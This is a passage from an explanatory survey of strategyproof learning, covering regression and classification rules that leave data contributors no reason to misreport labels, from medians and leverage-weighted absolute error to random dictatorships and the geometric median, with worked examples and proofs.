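Staying silent doesn't help either. If someone withholds her label, the learner fits the other labels as well as it can, and the result is never better for her than if she had reported honestly. The argument works for curves as well as lines, provided that any blend of two allowed models is also allowed. It requires each person to have only one data point.

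### From resistant lines to a gap between 2 and *n*

*Strategy-proof estimators for simple regression* (Perote and Perote-Pena, 2004) was the first paper to look for strategyproof ways to fit a line. It proposed a family of rules built from medians of angles. The learner picks two groups of contributors using only their public points. For each contributor in one group, it finds the median angle towards the contributors in the other. It then takes the median of those medians and draws the line through the data points of the two contributors who produced it. The resistant line from the Valencia experiment belongs to this family.

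They claimed that the rule is strategyproof whenever the two groups have no members in common, or the second contains the first. In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata, Procaccia and Shah identify a mistake in the proof and give counterexamples to both claims. In one, the first group has points at (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 1.9), and the second has points at (0, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). The honest line is flat at 1. The person at $x = 4$ wants 3, and by reporting 1.8 she raises her prediction from 1 to 1.8. The rule is strategyproof if the groups are identical, if a vertical line separates them, or if they have no members in common and one of them has a single member. The resistant line uses groups separated by a vertical line, so the Valencia experiment did use a strategyproof rule.

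Chen and colleagues also extended the resistant line to any number of features, and showed that minimising absolute error stays group strategyproof if the learner adds a convex penalty or gives people different weights that don't depend on anyone's label. Small changes to these rules can stop them being strategyproof. When the learner is estimating a single number, any fixed percentile of the reports resists misreporting as well as the median does. But *quantile regression*, the standard way to fit a line to a percentile, isn't strategyproof. In their example with 20 points and the 40th percentile, somebody with a true label of 7.4 gains by reporting 2,000.

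Chen and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the best regression rule that gives contributors no reason to misreport has a squared error between 2 and $n$ times the minimum possible, where $n$ is the number of contributors.

The lower bound follows from how any strategyproof rule must treat one person. Once the others have reported, there must be a range, which doesn't depend on her own label, such that her prediction equals her label if the label is inside the range and equals the nearest end of the range otherwise. Suppose everyone else's label is 0 and her leverage is one half. If her true label is $Y$, least squares has an error of $Y^2/2$. If the range extends above 0, let her true label be its upper end. The rule then fits her exactly, and any line that does so has an error of at least $Y^2$, twice the minimum. If the range doesn't extend above 0, let her true label be 1. Her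 prediction is then 0 or less, so her error alone is at least 1, which is again at least twice the minimum.

The upper bound comes from minimising absolute error. Let $\hat r_i$ be the errors under that rule and $r^*_i$ the errors under least squares. Then

$$\sum_i \hat r_i^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i |\hat r_i|\Big)^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i |r^*_i|\Big)^2 \;\le\; n \sum_i (r^*_i)^2 .$$

The middle step holds because the rule makes the sum of absolute errors as small as possible, and the last is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

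Losses this large can happen. Suppose the model is a line through the origin, so only its slope can vary. A hundred people at $x = 1$ have a label of 0, and one person at $x = 99$ has a label of 99. Raising the slope from 0 to 1 adds an absolute error of 1 for each of the hundred people and removes an error of 99 for the other person. The total absolute error rises by 1, so the rule keeps the slope at 0, with a squared error of 9,801. Least squares picks a slope of about 0.99, with a squared error of about 99.

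### Weighting errors by leverage

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues showed that the price of strategyproofness is exactly $d + 1$ for rules that don't use chance, where $d$ is the number of coefficients, including the intercept. For a straight line, it is 3, regardless of the number of contributors.

Their rule still minimises absolute errors, but it multiplies each one by the square root of the contributor's leverage $h_i$:

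$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_i \sqrt{h_i}\,\big|y_i - \text{prediction at } x_i\big| .$$

The leverages depend only on the public points, so Chen and colleagues' result on weights implies that the rule stays group strategyproof. At $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$, the average is 1.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 5. The leverages are $1/4 + 2.25/5 = 0.7$ at the two ends and $1/4 + 0.25/5 = 0.3$ at the two middle points. The weights are 0.84 at the ends and 0.55 in the middle, so an error at an end counts about 1.5 times as much as one in the middle.

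With true labels of 0, 1, 2 and 7, least squares has a squared error of 4.8. The weighted rule fits a line through the two end points and has an error of 8.9, which is 1.9 times that of least squares. With equal weights, the rule fits $y = x$ and has an error of 16, which is 3.3 times that of least squares and exceeds the new bound.

The proof has four steps. In them, $r^*$ is the list of least-squares errors, $\hat r$ is the list of errors under the weighted rule, $H$ is the matrix that turns labels into least-squares predictions, and $W(r) = \sum_i \sqrt{h_i}\,|r_i|$ is the weighted total. The numbers in brackets are for our four contributors.

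1. The squared error of any line is the least-squares error plus the squared distance between its predictions and the least-squares predictions, so $\|\hat r\|^2 = \|r^*\|^2 + \|H\hat r\|^2$. (8.9 = 4.8 + 4.1, so the distance is 2.02.)
2. This distance is at most $W(\hat r)$. Raising the label at $x = 3$ by 1 moves the four least-squares predictions by −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The squares of these add up to 0.7, her leverage, so the shift has a length of $\sqrt{0.7}$. In general, one unit of error at point $i$ contributes a shift of length $\sqrt{h_i}$, and the combined shift can't be longer than the separate ones added together. ($W(\hat r)$ = 2.19.)
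3. The rule picks the line with the smallest $W$, so $W(\hat r) \le W(r^*)$. ($W(r^*)$ = 2.77.)
4. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $W(r^*) \le \sqrt{\sum_i h_i}\,\|r^*\| = \sqrt{d}\,\|r^*\|$. (The right-hand side is 3.10.)

The extra error is therefore at most $d$ times the least-squares error, so the total error is at most $d + 1$ times the least-squares error. The square root is needed for the second step, where each weight has to match the length of the shift that an error can cause.

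When the learner fits a single number, all the leverages are equal, the rule becomes the median, and the bound is 2. If the learner restricts the coefficients to a convex set, for instance by fixing the intercept, $d$ counts only the directions in which they can vary. Huang and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof rule has a better guarantee, even one that picks at random which strategyproof rule to apply.

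In the example with 101 people, the weighted rule gives a slope of 1 and a squared error of 100, barely more than least squares. But the person at $x = 99$ now gets whatever slope she asks for. She has no reason to lie if she only wants a good prediction for herself, but a saboteur in her place could set the slope to a million, which the equal-weight rule would have prevented. So the weights that improve the worst case for honest data can also make the model easier to sabotage.

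A guarantee of $d + 1$ is useful for a model with a few coefficients and many contributors. With ten coefficients and 10,000 people, it cuts the worst case from 10,000 times the best possible error to 11 times. Eleven times is still a lot, but that limit covers even the least favourable labels, and the error in our four-contributor example was well below its limit. With thousands of coefficients, the guarantee is too loose to be of much use.

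### Fitting some reports exactly, at random

A rule that chooses the model partly at random can lose less accuracy, but only if contributors have the right attitude to risk. When the rule involves no chance, knowing that contributors prefer closer predictions is enough to tell whether lying helps them. With a random rule, lying may bring a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss, so whether a contributor lies depends on how much she minds large errors.

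For a single number, the rule of Huang and colleagues returns the mean half the time and a randomly chosen report otherwise. Suppose again that five people hold 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, and that the person at 11 reports 12. Suppose also that her loss is the absolute error, the distance between the result and 11. Half the time, the rule returns the mean, which her lie moves from 5 to 5.2, reducing her error by 0.2. One time in ten, it returns her own report, and her error is 1 instead of 0. Each effect changes her average error by 0.1, so they cancel and she gains nothing by lying. The same is true for any number of people and any exaggeration that doesn't push the mean past her true value. A larger exaggeration increases her average error.

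The mean has the smallest possible squared error and a random report has twice as much on average, so the mixture's expected squared error is 1.5 times the minimum. On these five values it is 75, compared with 55 for the median. With three people at 0 and two at 10, it is 180, compared with 200 for the median. The mixture therefore has a better worst case than the median, but it does not have a lower error on every set of values. Huang and colleagues note that Feldman and Wilf found the best ratio of 3/2 for this case in 2013.

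For models with more coefficients, the learner draws a few contributors at random, makes the model pass exactly through their reports, and uses least squares to choose among the models that do. With a line, it draws one person, with probability proportional to leverage. At $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$, the chances are 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%. If the person at $x = 3$ is drawn, each unit of exaggeration moves her prediction one unit away from her true value, for an expected loss of 0.35. If somebody else is drawn, the line has to pass through that person's report, so she can move it less than before. Weighted by their probabilities, these other draws let each unit of exaggeration move her prediction 0.35 units in the direction she wants, so the expected gain and loss cancel out again.

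In general, the learner fits $b$ reports exactly, and it favours sets of people whose points are well spread out. A person with leverage $h_i$ has a chance $\frac{b}{d}h_i$ of selection and keeps an average influence of $\frac{d-b}{d}h_i$ through the cases where the learner passes her over. Honesty is safe if the first is at least as large as the second, which means fitting at least half as many reports as there are coefficients. Each extra exact fit leaves less freedom to suit everybody else, and the error can be up to $(d+1)/(d-b+1)$ times the minimum. So the learner should take $b = d/2$, or, if $d$ is odd, toss a coin between the whole numbers on either side. The ratio is then

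$$2 - \frac{1}{\lceil d/2 \rceil + 1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is 1.5 for a line and 1.83 for ten coefficients, and it never reaches 2. Huang and colleagues prove that no rule does better when people care about absolute error. They had begun with a version that fits $d$ reports exactly, and ChatGPT suggested fitting fewer. It also derived the $d + 1$ guarantee for the weighted rule.

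Randomness doesn't help if people care about squared error. Suppose the person at 11 again reports 12. When the learner uses the mean, her loss falls from 36 to 33.64, which lowers her expected loss by 1.18. When it picks her report, her loss rises from 0 to 1, which raises her expected loss by 0.1. Lying now benefits her, because squared error rises very little for a small miss near her true value but falls a lot when the distant mean moves closer.

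One could try to repair the lottery by adding outcomes that punish exaggeration. Take two people with reports $u$ and $v$, and let the learner return $(1-T)u + Tv$, where $T$ is random and doesn't depend on the reports. If the first person adds a small amount δ to her report, her expected squared error changes by about $2\delta(v-u)\,\mathbb{E}[T(1-T)]$. Honesty requires this to be zero, so $\mathbb{E}[T(1-T)] = 0$. But the total squared error of the two people is

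$$(u-v)^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[T^2 + (1-T)^2\big] = (u-v)^2\big(1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[T(1-T)]\big) = (u-v)^2,$$

which is twice the minimum and exactly what picking one of them at random would give. For example, suppose they are at 0 and 10. The midpoint has a squared error of 50. To keep people honest, the learner could choose the midpoint half the time and otherwise overshoot to −2.07 or 12.07, where the error is 150. The average is 100 again, so the overshooting cancels the whole benefit of the midpoint.

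Huang and colleagues extend this to any number of coefficients with a design in which $d + 1$ people's predictions must add up to zero. If the true labels add up to $\tau$, the best fit shares the miss equally and has a squared error of $\tau^2/(d+1)$. When people care about squared error, honesty forces each person's expected loss to grow, as her label rises, at twice the rate of her average miss. At any stage, the misses add up to the sum $s$ of the labels. Adding up the losses as $s$ goes from 0 to $\tau$ gives $\int_0^\tau 2s\,ds = \tau^2$, which is $d + 1$ times the minimum. (The full proof averages over many sets of labels, because each person's label rises along a different path.)

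If people's loss is any positive power of the error except the square, some lottery beats $d + 1$. But the learner has to know the power to design the right lottery, and real contributors probably don't all share one. The learner can use the weighted rule without knowing the power, so it is the safer choice despite its worse guarantee.

### When everyone games least squares

Most organisations that fit a regression use least squares or something close to it. Hossain and Shah study what happens if organisations keep using these methods and contributors exaggerate as much as it suits them, within fixed limits on what they can report.

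Under least squares, the game always has an equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only her own. In it, each person either gets exactly the prediction she wants, or wants a higher one and already reports the maximum, or wants a lower one and already reports the minimum. There may be several equilibria, but they all produce the same line. If two equilibria gave different lines, anyone with a higher prediction in the second would have to report the same or less there, and anyone with a lower prediction would have to report the same or more. This is impossible because, when least squares predictions change, at least one must move in the same direction as that person's report.

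The equilibrium line is also the line some strategyproof rule would have picked from honest labels. That rule builds in everybody's exaggeration, as the median with evenly spaced phantom voters did in the earlier example with five people. So contributors who game least squares in effect replace it with a strategyproof rule that nobody chose.

Taking the mean of the reports can be very inaccurate when people misreport. Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 50, one person's true value is 40, and the other four people's is 50. The honest mean is 48, with a total squared error of 80. If the first person reports 0, the mean drops to exactly 40, their true value. The others already report the maximum, so they can't raise their reports to offset this. The squared error is now 400, five times as much. With $n$ people, this ratio can reach $n$, even if only one of them is strategic. The median in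 this example is 50, with a squared error of 100.

With a line, the ratio has no upper limit. Hossain and Shah place two people at the ends, $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and two more in the middle, a small distance ε apart. Suppose ε is 0.1 and labels run from 0 to 100. The people at the ends want 0 and 100, and those in the middle want about 45.5 and 54.5. A line fitted to honest labels misses the middle pair by about 0.5 each and the ends by 0.05. The person who wants 45.5 finds this line too low and reports 100, while the person who wants 54.5 finds it too high and reports 0. Their reports tilt the line so that it passes exactly through the labels they want, but it misses the ends by 5.4. The squared error is 101 times the minimum. In general it is $1 + 1/\varepsilon^2$ times the minimum, which grows without limit as the middle pair move closer together. On the same data, the leverage-weighted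 rule's squared error is at most three times the minimum.

The two people in the middle would need many rounds to do this damage. If they start from honest reports and take turns responding to each other, each correction partly undoes the other person's, and they never quite reach the equilibrium. But in Hossain and Shah's simulations on more ordinary data, contributors who took turns in this way reached it quickly.

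The average damage in those simulations was also much smaller than the worst case. It fell as contributors were added and rose as features were added, fastest when there were almost as many features as contributors. It disappeared only when the two numbers were equal, because the model could then give all contributors exactly the predictions they wanted. On one of two housing datasets, the squared error rose by 27% when 10% of the simulated contributors were strategic and doubled when all of them were, while the damage was milder on the other dataset.

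In the simulations with artificial data, minimising absolute error with equal weights was at least as accurate as least squares once every contributor had misreported to steer the result. But on the second housing dataset, least squares was still more accurate when only a small share of contributors were strategic. An organisation that expects most people to be honest may therefore lose more accuracy by switching to a strategyproof rule than it would lose to the few who exaggerate.

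## What changes when each contributor labels many points?

When each person has one label and cares about one prediction, no one can gain by misreporting to a model that minimises absolute error. But a labeler or a store manager usually supplies many labels and judges the model by how well it does on all of them together. She may then gain by giving a false label on one item to improve the model's fit on the others.

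Suppose the model is again a single number and the learner minimises absolute error, so it returns the median of all the labels. Anna's three labels are 10, 10 and 0, and Ben's two are 0. The median of the five is 0, and Anna's errors add up to 20. If she reports 10 three times, the median rises to 10, her total error falls to 10, and Ben's rises from 0 to 20.

The proof for contributors with one label fails here at its first step, which assumes that a misreporter would never accept a prediction that moves away from her true label. The prediction for Anna's third item moves from 0, which was exactly right, to 10. She accepts the extra error of 10 because her error on the other two items falls by 20.

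### Fitting each contributor first

Dekel and colleagues propose a fix called *project-and-fit*. The learner finds the best model for each contributor alone, replaces her labels with that model's predictions, and then fits one model to everyone's replaced labels. Anna's best number is 10, so her labels become 10, 10 and 10. Ben's stay at 0 and 0, and the median of all five labels is 10. Anna no longer needs to lie, because the learner has already made the change she would have made. Each person in effect reports only her best number, and she has no reason to misreport it because the learner takes the median.

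The rule is strategyproof. Dekel and colleagues state that it is also group strategyproof, though this needs a small proviso about ties. If Anna's labels are 0 and 10, every number from 0 to 10 gives her the same total error, so she can report 10 twice to help a friend without increasing her own error. This can't happen if each person has an odd number of labels.

Project-and-fit can have up to three times the smallest possible absolute error. Suppose it returns $a$, and the best number $a^*$ is higher by $d$.

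1. At least half of the replaced labels are at or below $a$, because $a$ is their median. If a contributor's own best number is at or below $a$, so are at least half of her true labels. At least a quarter of all true labels are therefore at or below $a$.
2. Each of those labels is $d$ further from $a^*$ than from $a$. So even the best number has an average error of at least $d/4$.
3. The other labels, at most three quarters of the total, are each at most $d$ further from $a$ than from $a^*$. The rule's average error therefore exceeds the minimum by at most $3d/4 - d/4 = d/2$, which is at most twice the minimum.

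The error can come close to this limit. In one example, 101 people have 101 labels each. Fifty of them have only zeros, and the other 51 have 51 tens and 50 zeros each, so they narrowly prefer 10. The rule returns 10 and misses 7,600 labels, whereas returning 0 would have missed only 2,601.

The same guarantee holds for a line through the origin with one feature. A label $y$ at point $x$ counts as $|x|$ votes for the slope $y/x$, so the fitted slope is again a median.

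No strategyproof rule without payments or chance can guarantee a ratio below 3 for these models. Dekel and colleagues show why compromising between contributors doesn't avoid this limit. Suppose all of Anna's labels are 1 and all of Ben's are 0. Any number in between is within half a unit of one of them, say Anna. Then change Ben's labels to −1. The result can't move closer to 0, since otherwise a Ben whose true labels are 0 would gain by reporting −1. It must therefore be within half a unit of either Anna's 1 or Ben's −1. Repeating this doubles the gap each time, until the two are a thousand units apart and the result is still within half a unit of one of them. Suppose that barely more than half of that person's labels are really where they reported them, and the rest agree with the other person. Their favourite number hasn't changed, so a strategyproof rule has to return a number just as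 close to it as before, even though almost three quarters of all the labels are now at the other end.

### Models with more than one coefficient

Project-and-fit is no longer strategyproof when the line can have an intercept. Suppose Anna's labels are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 4$, and Ben's are 1 at $x = 1$ and 0 at $x = 2$. A line can fit either person's labels exactly, so the learner leaves all the labels unchanged. The joint fit is $y = x/4$, which gives Ben a total error of 1.25. If he reports 1 at both his points, the fit becomes the flat line $y = 1$ and his error on his true labels falls to 1.

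Dekel and colleagues conjecture that no better rule exists for linear models through the origin with at least two features, which include a line with an intercept if one feature always equals 1. They conjecture that if contributors have at least three labels each, every strategyproof rule that can return any model in the class follows one fixed person. The requirement that any model be possible is mild, because a rule has an infinite approximation ratio if it returns a different model when one fits everybody's labels perfectly.

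Fitting a line to only one person's labels can be arbitrarily worse than fitting it to everyone's. Suppose Anna's labels are 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 0.01$, and Ben's are 1 at $x = 1$ and $x = 1.01$. The line $y = x$ has a total error of 0.02. Anna's own best line is flat at 0 and has a total error of 2 on Ben's labels, a hundred times as much. Ben's best line is just as bad for Anna. This ratio grows without limit as each person's points get closer together.

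This is still a conjecture. The main evidence is a theorem by Border and Jordan about choosing a point in a multidimensional space. They found that honest rules other than dictatorship exist if people's preferences about one coordinate don't depend on the others, but not if this condition is relaxed slightly. Preferences over regression models violate it, because the best slope depends on the intercept. By contrast, Huang and colleagues showed that when each person provides one label, the best strategyproof rule for fitting a straight line has, in the worst case, only three times the lowest possible squared error. Payments can restore honesty for any class of models.

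### Choosing between two classifiers

Contributors face the same temptation when labels are yes/no. Meir and colleagues imagine a committee of teaching assistants voting on whether to continue a strike. Each member reports how many assistants in their department support and oppose continuing, and the side with the larger total wins. In the economics department, 60% are opposed, but their representative reports that everybody is, to add more votes to the majority's side. If every assistant voted directly, nobody could gain by lying, since a false vote only helps the side the voter opposes.

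A strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee a ratio below 3 here either. Suppose there are two departments with 101 assistants each, one unanimously for the strike and the other unanimously against it. If the rule chooses to strike, it must also do so when the first department supports the strike by only 51 to 50, because otherwise that department's representative could get a strike by reporting unanimity. The rule then overrules 151 people when it could have overruled 51. If it chooses not to strike, the same argument works with the departments swapped. Counting all of a department's members as votes for its majority side achieves the ratio of 3, and is another form of project-and-fit.

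Choosing by lottery reduces the best ratio to 2. Let $w$ be the share of labels held by contributors who favour the better option. In the worst case, they are unanimous and the others are split almost evenly. The better option is then wrong on $(1-w)/2$ of the labels and the worse one on $(1+w)/2$. If the lottery picks the worse option with probability $q$, the ratio is

$$1 + \frac{2w\,q}{1-w}.$$

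If each side is drawn in proportion to its labels, then $q = 1-w$ and the ratio is $1 + 2w$, which approaches 3 as the minority shrinks. Meir and colleagues instead draw in proportion to the squares of the two shares, which makes a small minority much less likely to win. If $w$ is 0.9, the worse option's chance drops from 10% to about 1.2%, and the ratio drops from 2.8 to 1.22. The worst case is now an even split, where the ratio is 2. Contributors still gain nothing by lying, because a lie can only raise the chance of the option they like less.

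No strategyproof lottery can guarantee that the average number of people overruled is less than twice the minimum possible. When two departments of 101 people each want opposite options, the lottery gives one option at least an even chance. If the department that favours that option is instead split 51 to 50, the chance must stay the same, because otherwise the department could gain by misreporting its split. The lottery then overrules at least 101 people on average, while the better option would overrule only 51. The ratio approaches 2 as the departments grow.

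### When everyone judges the same items

With three or more classifiers to choose from, deterministic rules do much worse. For some sets of classifiers, the ratio of any deterministic strategyproof rule grows in proportion to the total number of labels.

In *Strategyproof Classification with Shared Inputs*, Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein obtain better results by assuming that all contributors judge the same items and care equally about each one, like the managers who train a spam filter on the same thousand emails. This assumption alone isn't enough for deterministic rules, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still forces some of them to follow one fixed manager. If the other 99 managers all want a different filter, the ratio is on the order of 100. Always following the manager with the most weight guarantees a ratio of $2n - 1$ for $n$ managers, and no rule of this type can do much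 better for every set of classifiers.

A random dictatorship does far better. The learner picks one manager at random and returns the filter that makes the fewest errors on her labels. As with a single number, nobody can affect who is picked, and the manager who is picked does best if she labeled honestly. Managers would have no reason to lie even if they knew who would be picked, so their attitude to risk doesn't matter, unlike in the lotteries that mix least squares with exact fits.

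The error stays bounded because managers who mostly agree with a common filter can't disagree too much with each other. Let $d$ be the share of emails on which two sets of labels differ. Write $f_i$ for manager $i$'s labels, $c_i$ for the best filter for her alone, and $c^*$ for the best filter for everyone. If manager $i$ wins the draw, manager $j$'s error is

$$d(c_i, f_j) \;\le\; d(c_i, f_i) + d(f_i, c^*) + d(c^*, f_j) \;\le\; 2\,d(f_i, c^*) + d(c^*, f_j).$$

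The first inequality holds because a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and the second because $c_i$ fits manager $i$ at least as well as $c^*$ does. Averaged over all winners and all managers, the right-hand side is three times the error of the best filter. The winner's own error is at most $d(f_i, c^*)$, rather than the three times that allowed by the general bound, so the ratio improves to $3 - 2/n$ when all managers count equally. If each manager has an allowed filter that matches her labels exactly, which may differ between managers, the ratio is $2 - 2/n$.

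The argument requires shared items, since the detour makes sense only if everyone measures distance on the same emails. In the regression example with Anna's points near 0 and Ben's near 1, we couldn't infer anything about his points from her best line. The argument also requires contributors to be equally interested in the items. If the head of sales cares only about emails from sales, the learner may choose a filter that fits her labels for everybody else's emails but fits her labels for sales emails less well. She can prevent this by mislabelling the emails she doesn't care about.

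If managers have different weights, drawing them in proportion to weight only guarantees a ratio of 3 minus twice the smallest weight. That is close to 3 if anyone has very little weight. Meir and colleagues restore the guarantee of $3 - 2/n$ for any weights by drawing manager $i$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}.$$

The other managers suffer most when manager $i$ wins, so dividing each weight $w_i$ by the others' total weight, $1 - w_i$, balances the harm. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the managers' chances of winning become about 74%, 21% and 5%, and the guarantee improves from 2.8 to 1.98. No strategyproof lottery can guarantee less than $3 - 2/n$ for every set of classifiers.

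Whether this guarantee is good enough depends on how much the contributors disagree. With ten managers, the ratio is 2.8. If the best filter is wrong on 2% of their labels, the random dictator's average error is at most 5.6%. If the best filter is wrong on 20%, the limit is 56%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin for each email. Meir and colleagues consider such guarantees of little use once the best possible error exceeds 5–10%. The rule also uses only one person's labels, so it can't average out careless mistakes.

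### Labelling only a sample

Managers care about all future emails but label only a sample, which rules out exact strategyproofness even with a single contributor. Suppose the learner can either block every email or let every email through. A manager considers most emails spam, but her sample happens to contain mostly emails she considers work-related. If she labels them honestly, the learner lets everything through, so she would do better to mark them all as spam. Payments don't solve this either, because there are no other contributors whose losses she could be charged for.

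A large sample limits how much a contributor can gain by lying. Suppose the sample is large enough that every model's average error on it is within ε/2 of its average error on all the emails she cares about. If the rule is strategyproof for the sample, lying can't reduce her error on the sample. It can then reduce her error on all the emails by at most ε, because the two errors differ by at most ε/2 for both the honest model and the model she gets by lying. Dekel and colleagues use this argument to show that project-and-fit is approximately group strategyproof for sampled data.

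To bound the error of the random dictatorship on new emails, Meir and colleagues have to assume something about how people behave when honesty isn't quite optimal. They consider two alternatives:

- *ε-truthful* contributors tell the truth unless they expect to gain at least ε by lying.
- *Purely rational* contributors use a strategy that is best whatever the others do, if they have one. Under a random dictatorship they do, which is to label the sample as their favourite filter would, even where they disagree with it.

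Either assumption gives an expected error of at most $3 - 2/n$ times the minimum, plus a small amount that shrinks as the sample grows. Purely rational contributors can be more useful than truthful ones, because their labels reflect what they want overall and don't depend on an unlucky sample. If there are only two filters, asking purely rational contributors about a single email is enough, since they will all label it according to the filter they prefer, whereas one email gives no guarantee with ε-truthful contributors. But purely rational contributors must know which filter suits them best across all emails, and someone who knew that could tell the developer directly.

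The sample sizes in the proofs are too large to guide practice. For a linear filter with ten features, 100 managers and an added error of at most 0.1, the formulas give about 1.4 million labels per manager under ε-truthfulness and 0.8 million under pure rationality. That many labels is enough even in the worst case, so a real filter may need far fewer.

### When the learner already has a prediction

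Developers usually have something to start from, such as last year's model or a small set of labels from people with no stake in the result. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2025) studies a learner given a prediction of the best model that may be wrong. When the model is a single number and error is measured as absolute error, the paper gives a strategyproof rule with a parameter γ between 0 and 2. The rule's ratio is at most $1 + \gamma$ if the prediction is right and at most $1 + 4/\gamma$ however wrong it is.

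The rule starts like project-and-fit, but the learner adds phantom labels at the predicted number before taking the median. Contributors can't influence the phantoms, so honesty remains their best choice. With a smaller γ, the learner adds more phantoms and so relies more on the prediction.

| γ | Phantom labels per 100 real ones | Ratio if the prediction is right | Ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
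| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 33 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 1.1 | 41 |

In the opening example, project-and-fit returned 10, although 0 fits Anna's and Ben's five labels best. With γ = 1 and a correct prediction of 0, the phantoms count as 1⅔ extra labels at 0. Together with Ben's two labels, they outweigh Anna's three replaced labels, so the learner returns 0.

Balkanski and Zhu prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule offers a better trade-off between the two guarantees. A developer who thinks the prediction has an 80% chance of being right can average the guarantees with weights of 80% and 20%. This average is smallest, at 2.6, when γ = 1, compared with 3 for ignoring the prediction. If the chance is 50% or less, ignoring the prediction is best by this measure. A slightly wrong prediction does little harm, however, because the guarantee worsens gradually as the prediction's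 error grows.

The same trade-off holds for lines through the origin with one feature and for choosing between two classifiers. With two classifiers, a lottery achieves a ratio of $1 + \gamma$ if the prediction is right and $1 + 1/\gamma$ if it is wrong, for γ up to 1. For example, it can guarantee 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second. With three or more classifiers, a prediction helps much less. For some sets of classifiers, any lottery that beats $3 - 2/n$ when the prediction is right has a ratio that grows with the number of contributors when the prediction is wrong.

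These guarantees also assume that contributors can't influence the prediction. If the developer uses last year's model as the prediction and the same people supply data each year, those people have a reason to misreport this year to shift next year's prediction.

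## Is it enough to limit how far one contributor can pull the model?

If Dekel and colleagues' conjecture is right, an exactly strategyproof rule for models with several coefficients has to follow one fixed contributor when each contributor supplies many labels. A developer might give up exact strategyproofness and cap each contributor's influence instead. Research on secure machine learning has produced many such caps, but most were designed for a different purpose.

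Limits on how far one contributor can pull the model are meant to make a learner Byzantine-robust, and such a learner can be designed on the assumption that most contributors are honest. A strategyproof learner must give no contributor a reason to lie, even if every contributor would lie when it helped them.

*Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why robustness can't replace strategyproofness. First, robust methods discard outliers on the assumption that most contributors are honest, and in a political dispute, discarding outliers silences minorities. Second, that assumption is false if most people are steering. Research on federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of data, is similarly split. According to *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), early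 work on robustness studied whether a few malicious updates can derail training, while a separate literature designs rewards.

### One unit of pull each

The *geometric median* is a good test of whether a cap is enough. Each person reports a point in a space with several dimensions, such as the settings of a content filter, and the learner picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports:

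$$g = \arg\min_z \sum_i \lVert z - \theta_i \rVert .$$

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In more dimensions, it is as if each person pulls the result towards their report with a force of 1, however far away the report is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel out. Under the mean, the pull grows with distance, so one person can put the result anywhere.

No minority can pull the geometric median arbitrarily far from the honest reports. Suppose 60 honest reports all lie within a distance $R$ of some centre, and 40 other contributors collude. Each contributor pulls the result toward their own report with one unit of force. If the result were far from the centre, the 60 honest pulls would all point back in nearly the same direction, and the colluders' 40 units couldn't balance them. At a distance $D > R$ from the centre, each honest pull has a component of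 at least $\sqrt{1 - R^2/D^2}$ toward the centre, so the colluders need $60\sqrt{1-R^2/D^2} \le 40$. They can therefore move the result at most about $1.34R$ from the centre.

This makes the geometric median a popular Byzantine-robust rule. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a person can still gain by misreporting under it.

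### Three people in a plane

Their simplest example has three people. One wants (0, 0), and another wants a point so far to the right that his pull always points right. The third, Carla, wants (0, 3.46).

Three pulls of equal strength cancel only if they point 120 degrees apart. If Carla reports honestly, they cancel at (1, 1.73), 2 units from the point she wants. If she instead reports (1, 3.46), the result moves to (1.5, 2.60), 1.73 units from that point, so honesty leaves her 1.15 times as far from her goal as lying does.

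Carla lies by reporting a point closer to the person on the far right than her true ideal is, not by exaggerating. Capping the strength of her pull stops her from gaining by exaggeration, but she can still choose its direction, and pulling toward her true ideal isn't the most useful choice for her. This can't happen in one dimension, because she can only pull left or right.

### When most of the disagreement lies along one axis

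The gain can be much larger than 1.15. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule *α-strategyproof* if no one who reports honestly ends up more than $1+\alpha$ times as far from their ideal as they would with their best lie. They prove that the geometric median isn't α-strategyproof for any α in two or more dimensions.

The problem arises when people disagree widely along one axis and mostly agree in directions perpendicular to it. If the result moves along that axis, the people far out at either end still pull in almost the same directions as before, so a small extra pull shifts it a long way. Their pulls do turn to oppose movement perpendicular to the axis.

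Suppose one extra contributor can shift the result by up to 9 units along the polarised axis but only 1 unit across it. The results she can reach fill an ellipse. Let her ideal be at (9.49, 0.63), measured from where the others would settle without her. If she is honest, her pull splits into 0.95 along the axis and 0.32 across it, and the result is (8.54, 0.32), which is 1 unit from her ideal. She does better if she misreports to put more of her pull along the axis, where it moves the result most. With a split of 0.99 and 0.11, the result is (8.95, 0.11), which is 0.75 units from her ideal.

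The factor grows as her ideal gets closer to the ellipse. If honesty would leave her 0.1 units short, the best lie leaves her 0.061 short, a factor of 1.64. The limit depends only on Λ, the ratio between the longest and shortest distances she can move the result:

$$1 + \alpha = \frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}} .$$

This value is 1 if all directions are equally easy, 1.67 for Λ = 9 and 5.05 for Λ = 100. It has no upper bound, so no α works for every population.

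However, the gain can be tiny even when the factor is large. In the last case she gained 0.039 units, compared with 0.25 when her ideal was further away. The whole ellipse also shrinks in proportion to the number of other people, because their combined resistance grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that misreporting helps a lot only when someone's ideal is in a very precise place, so strong incentives to misreport should be rare in practice.

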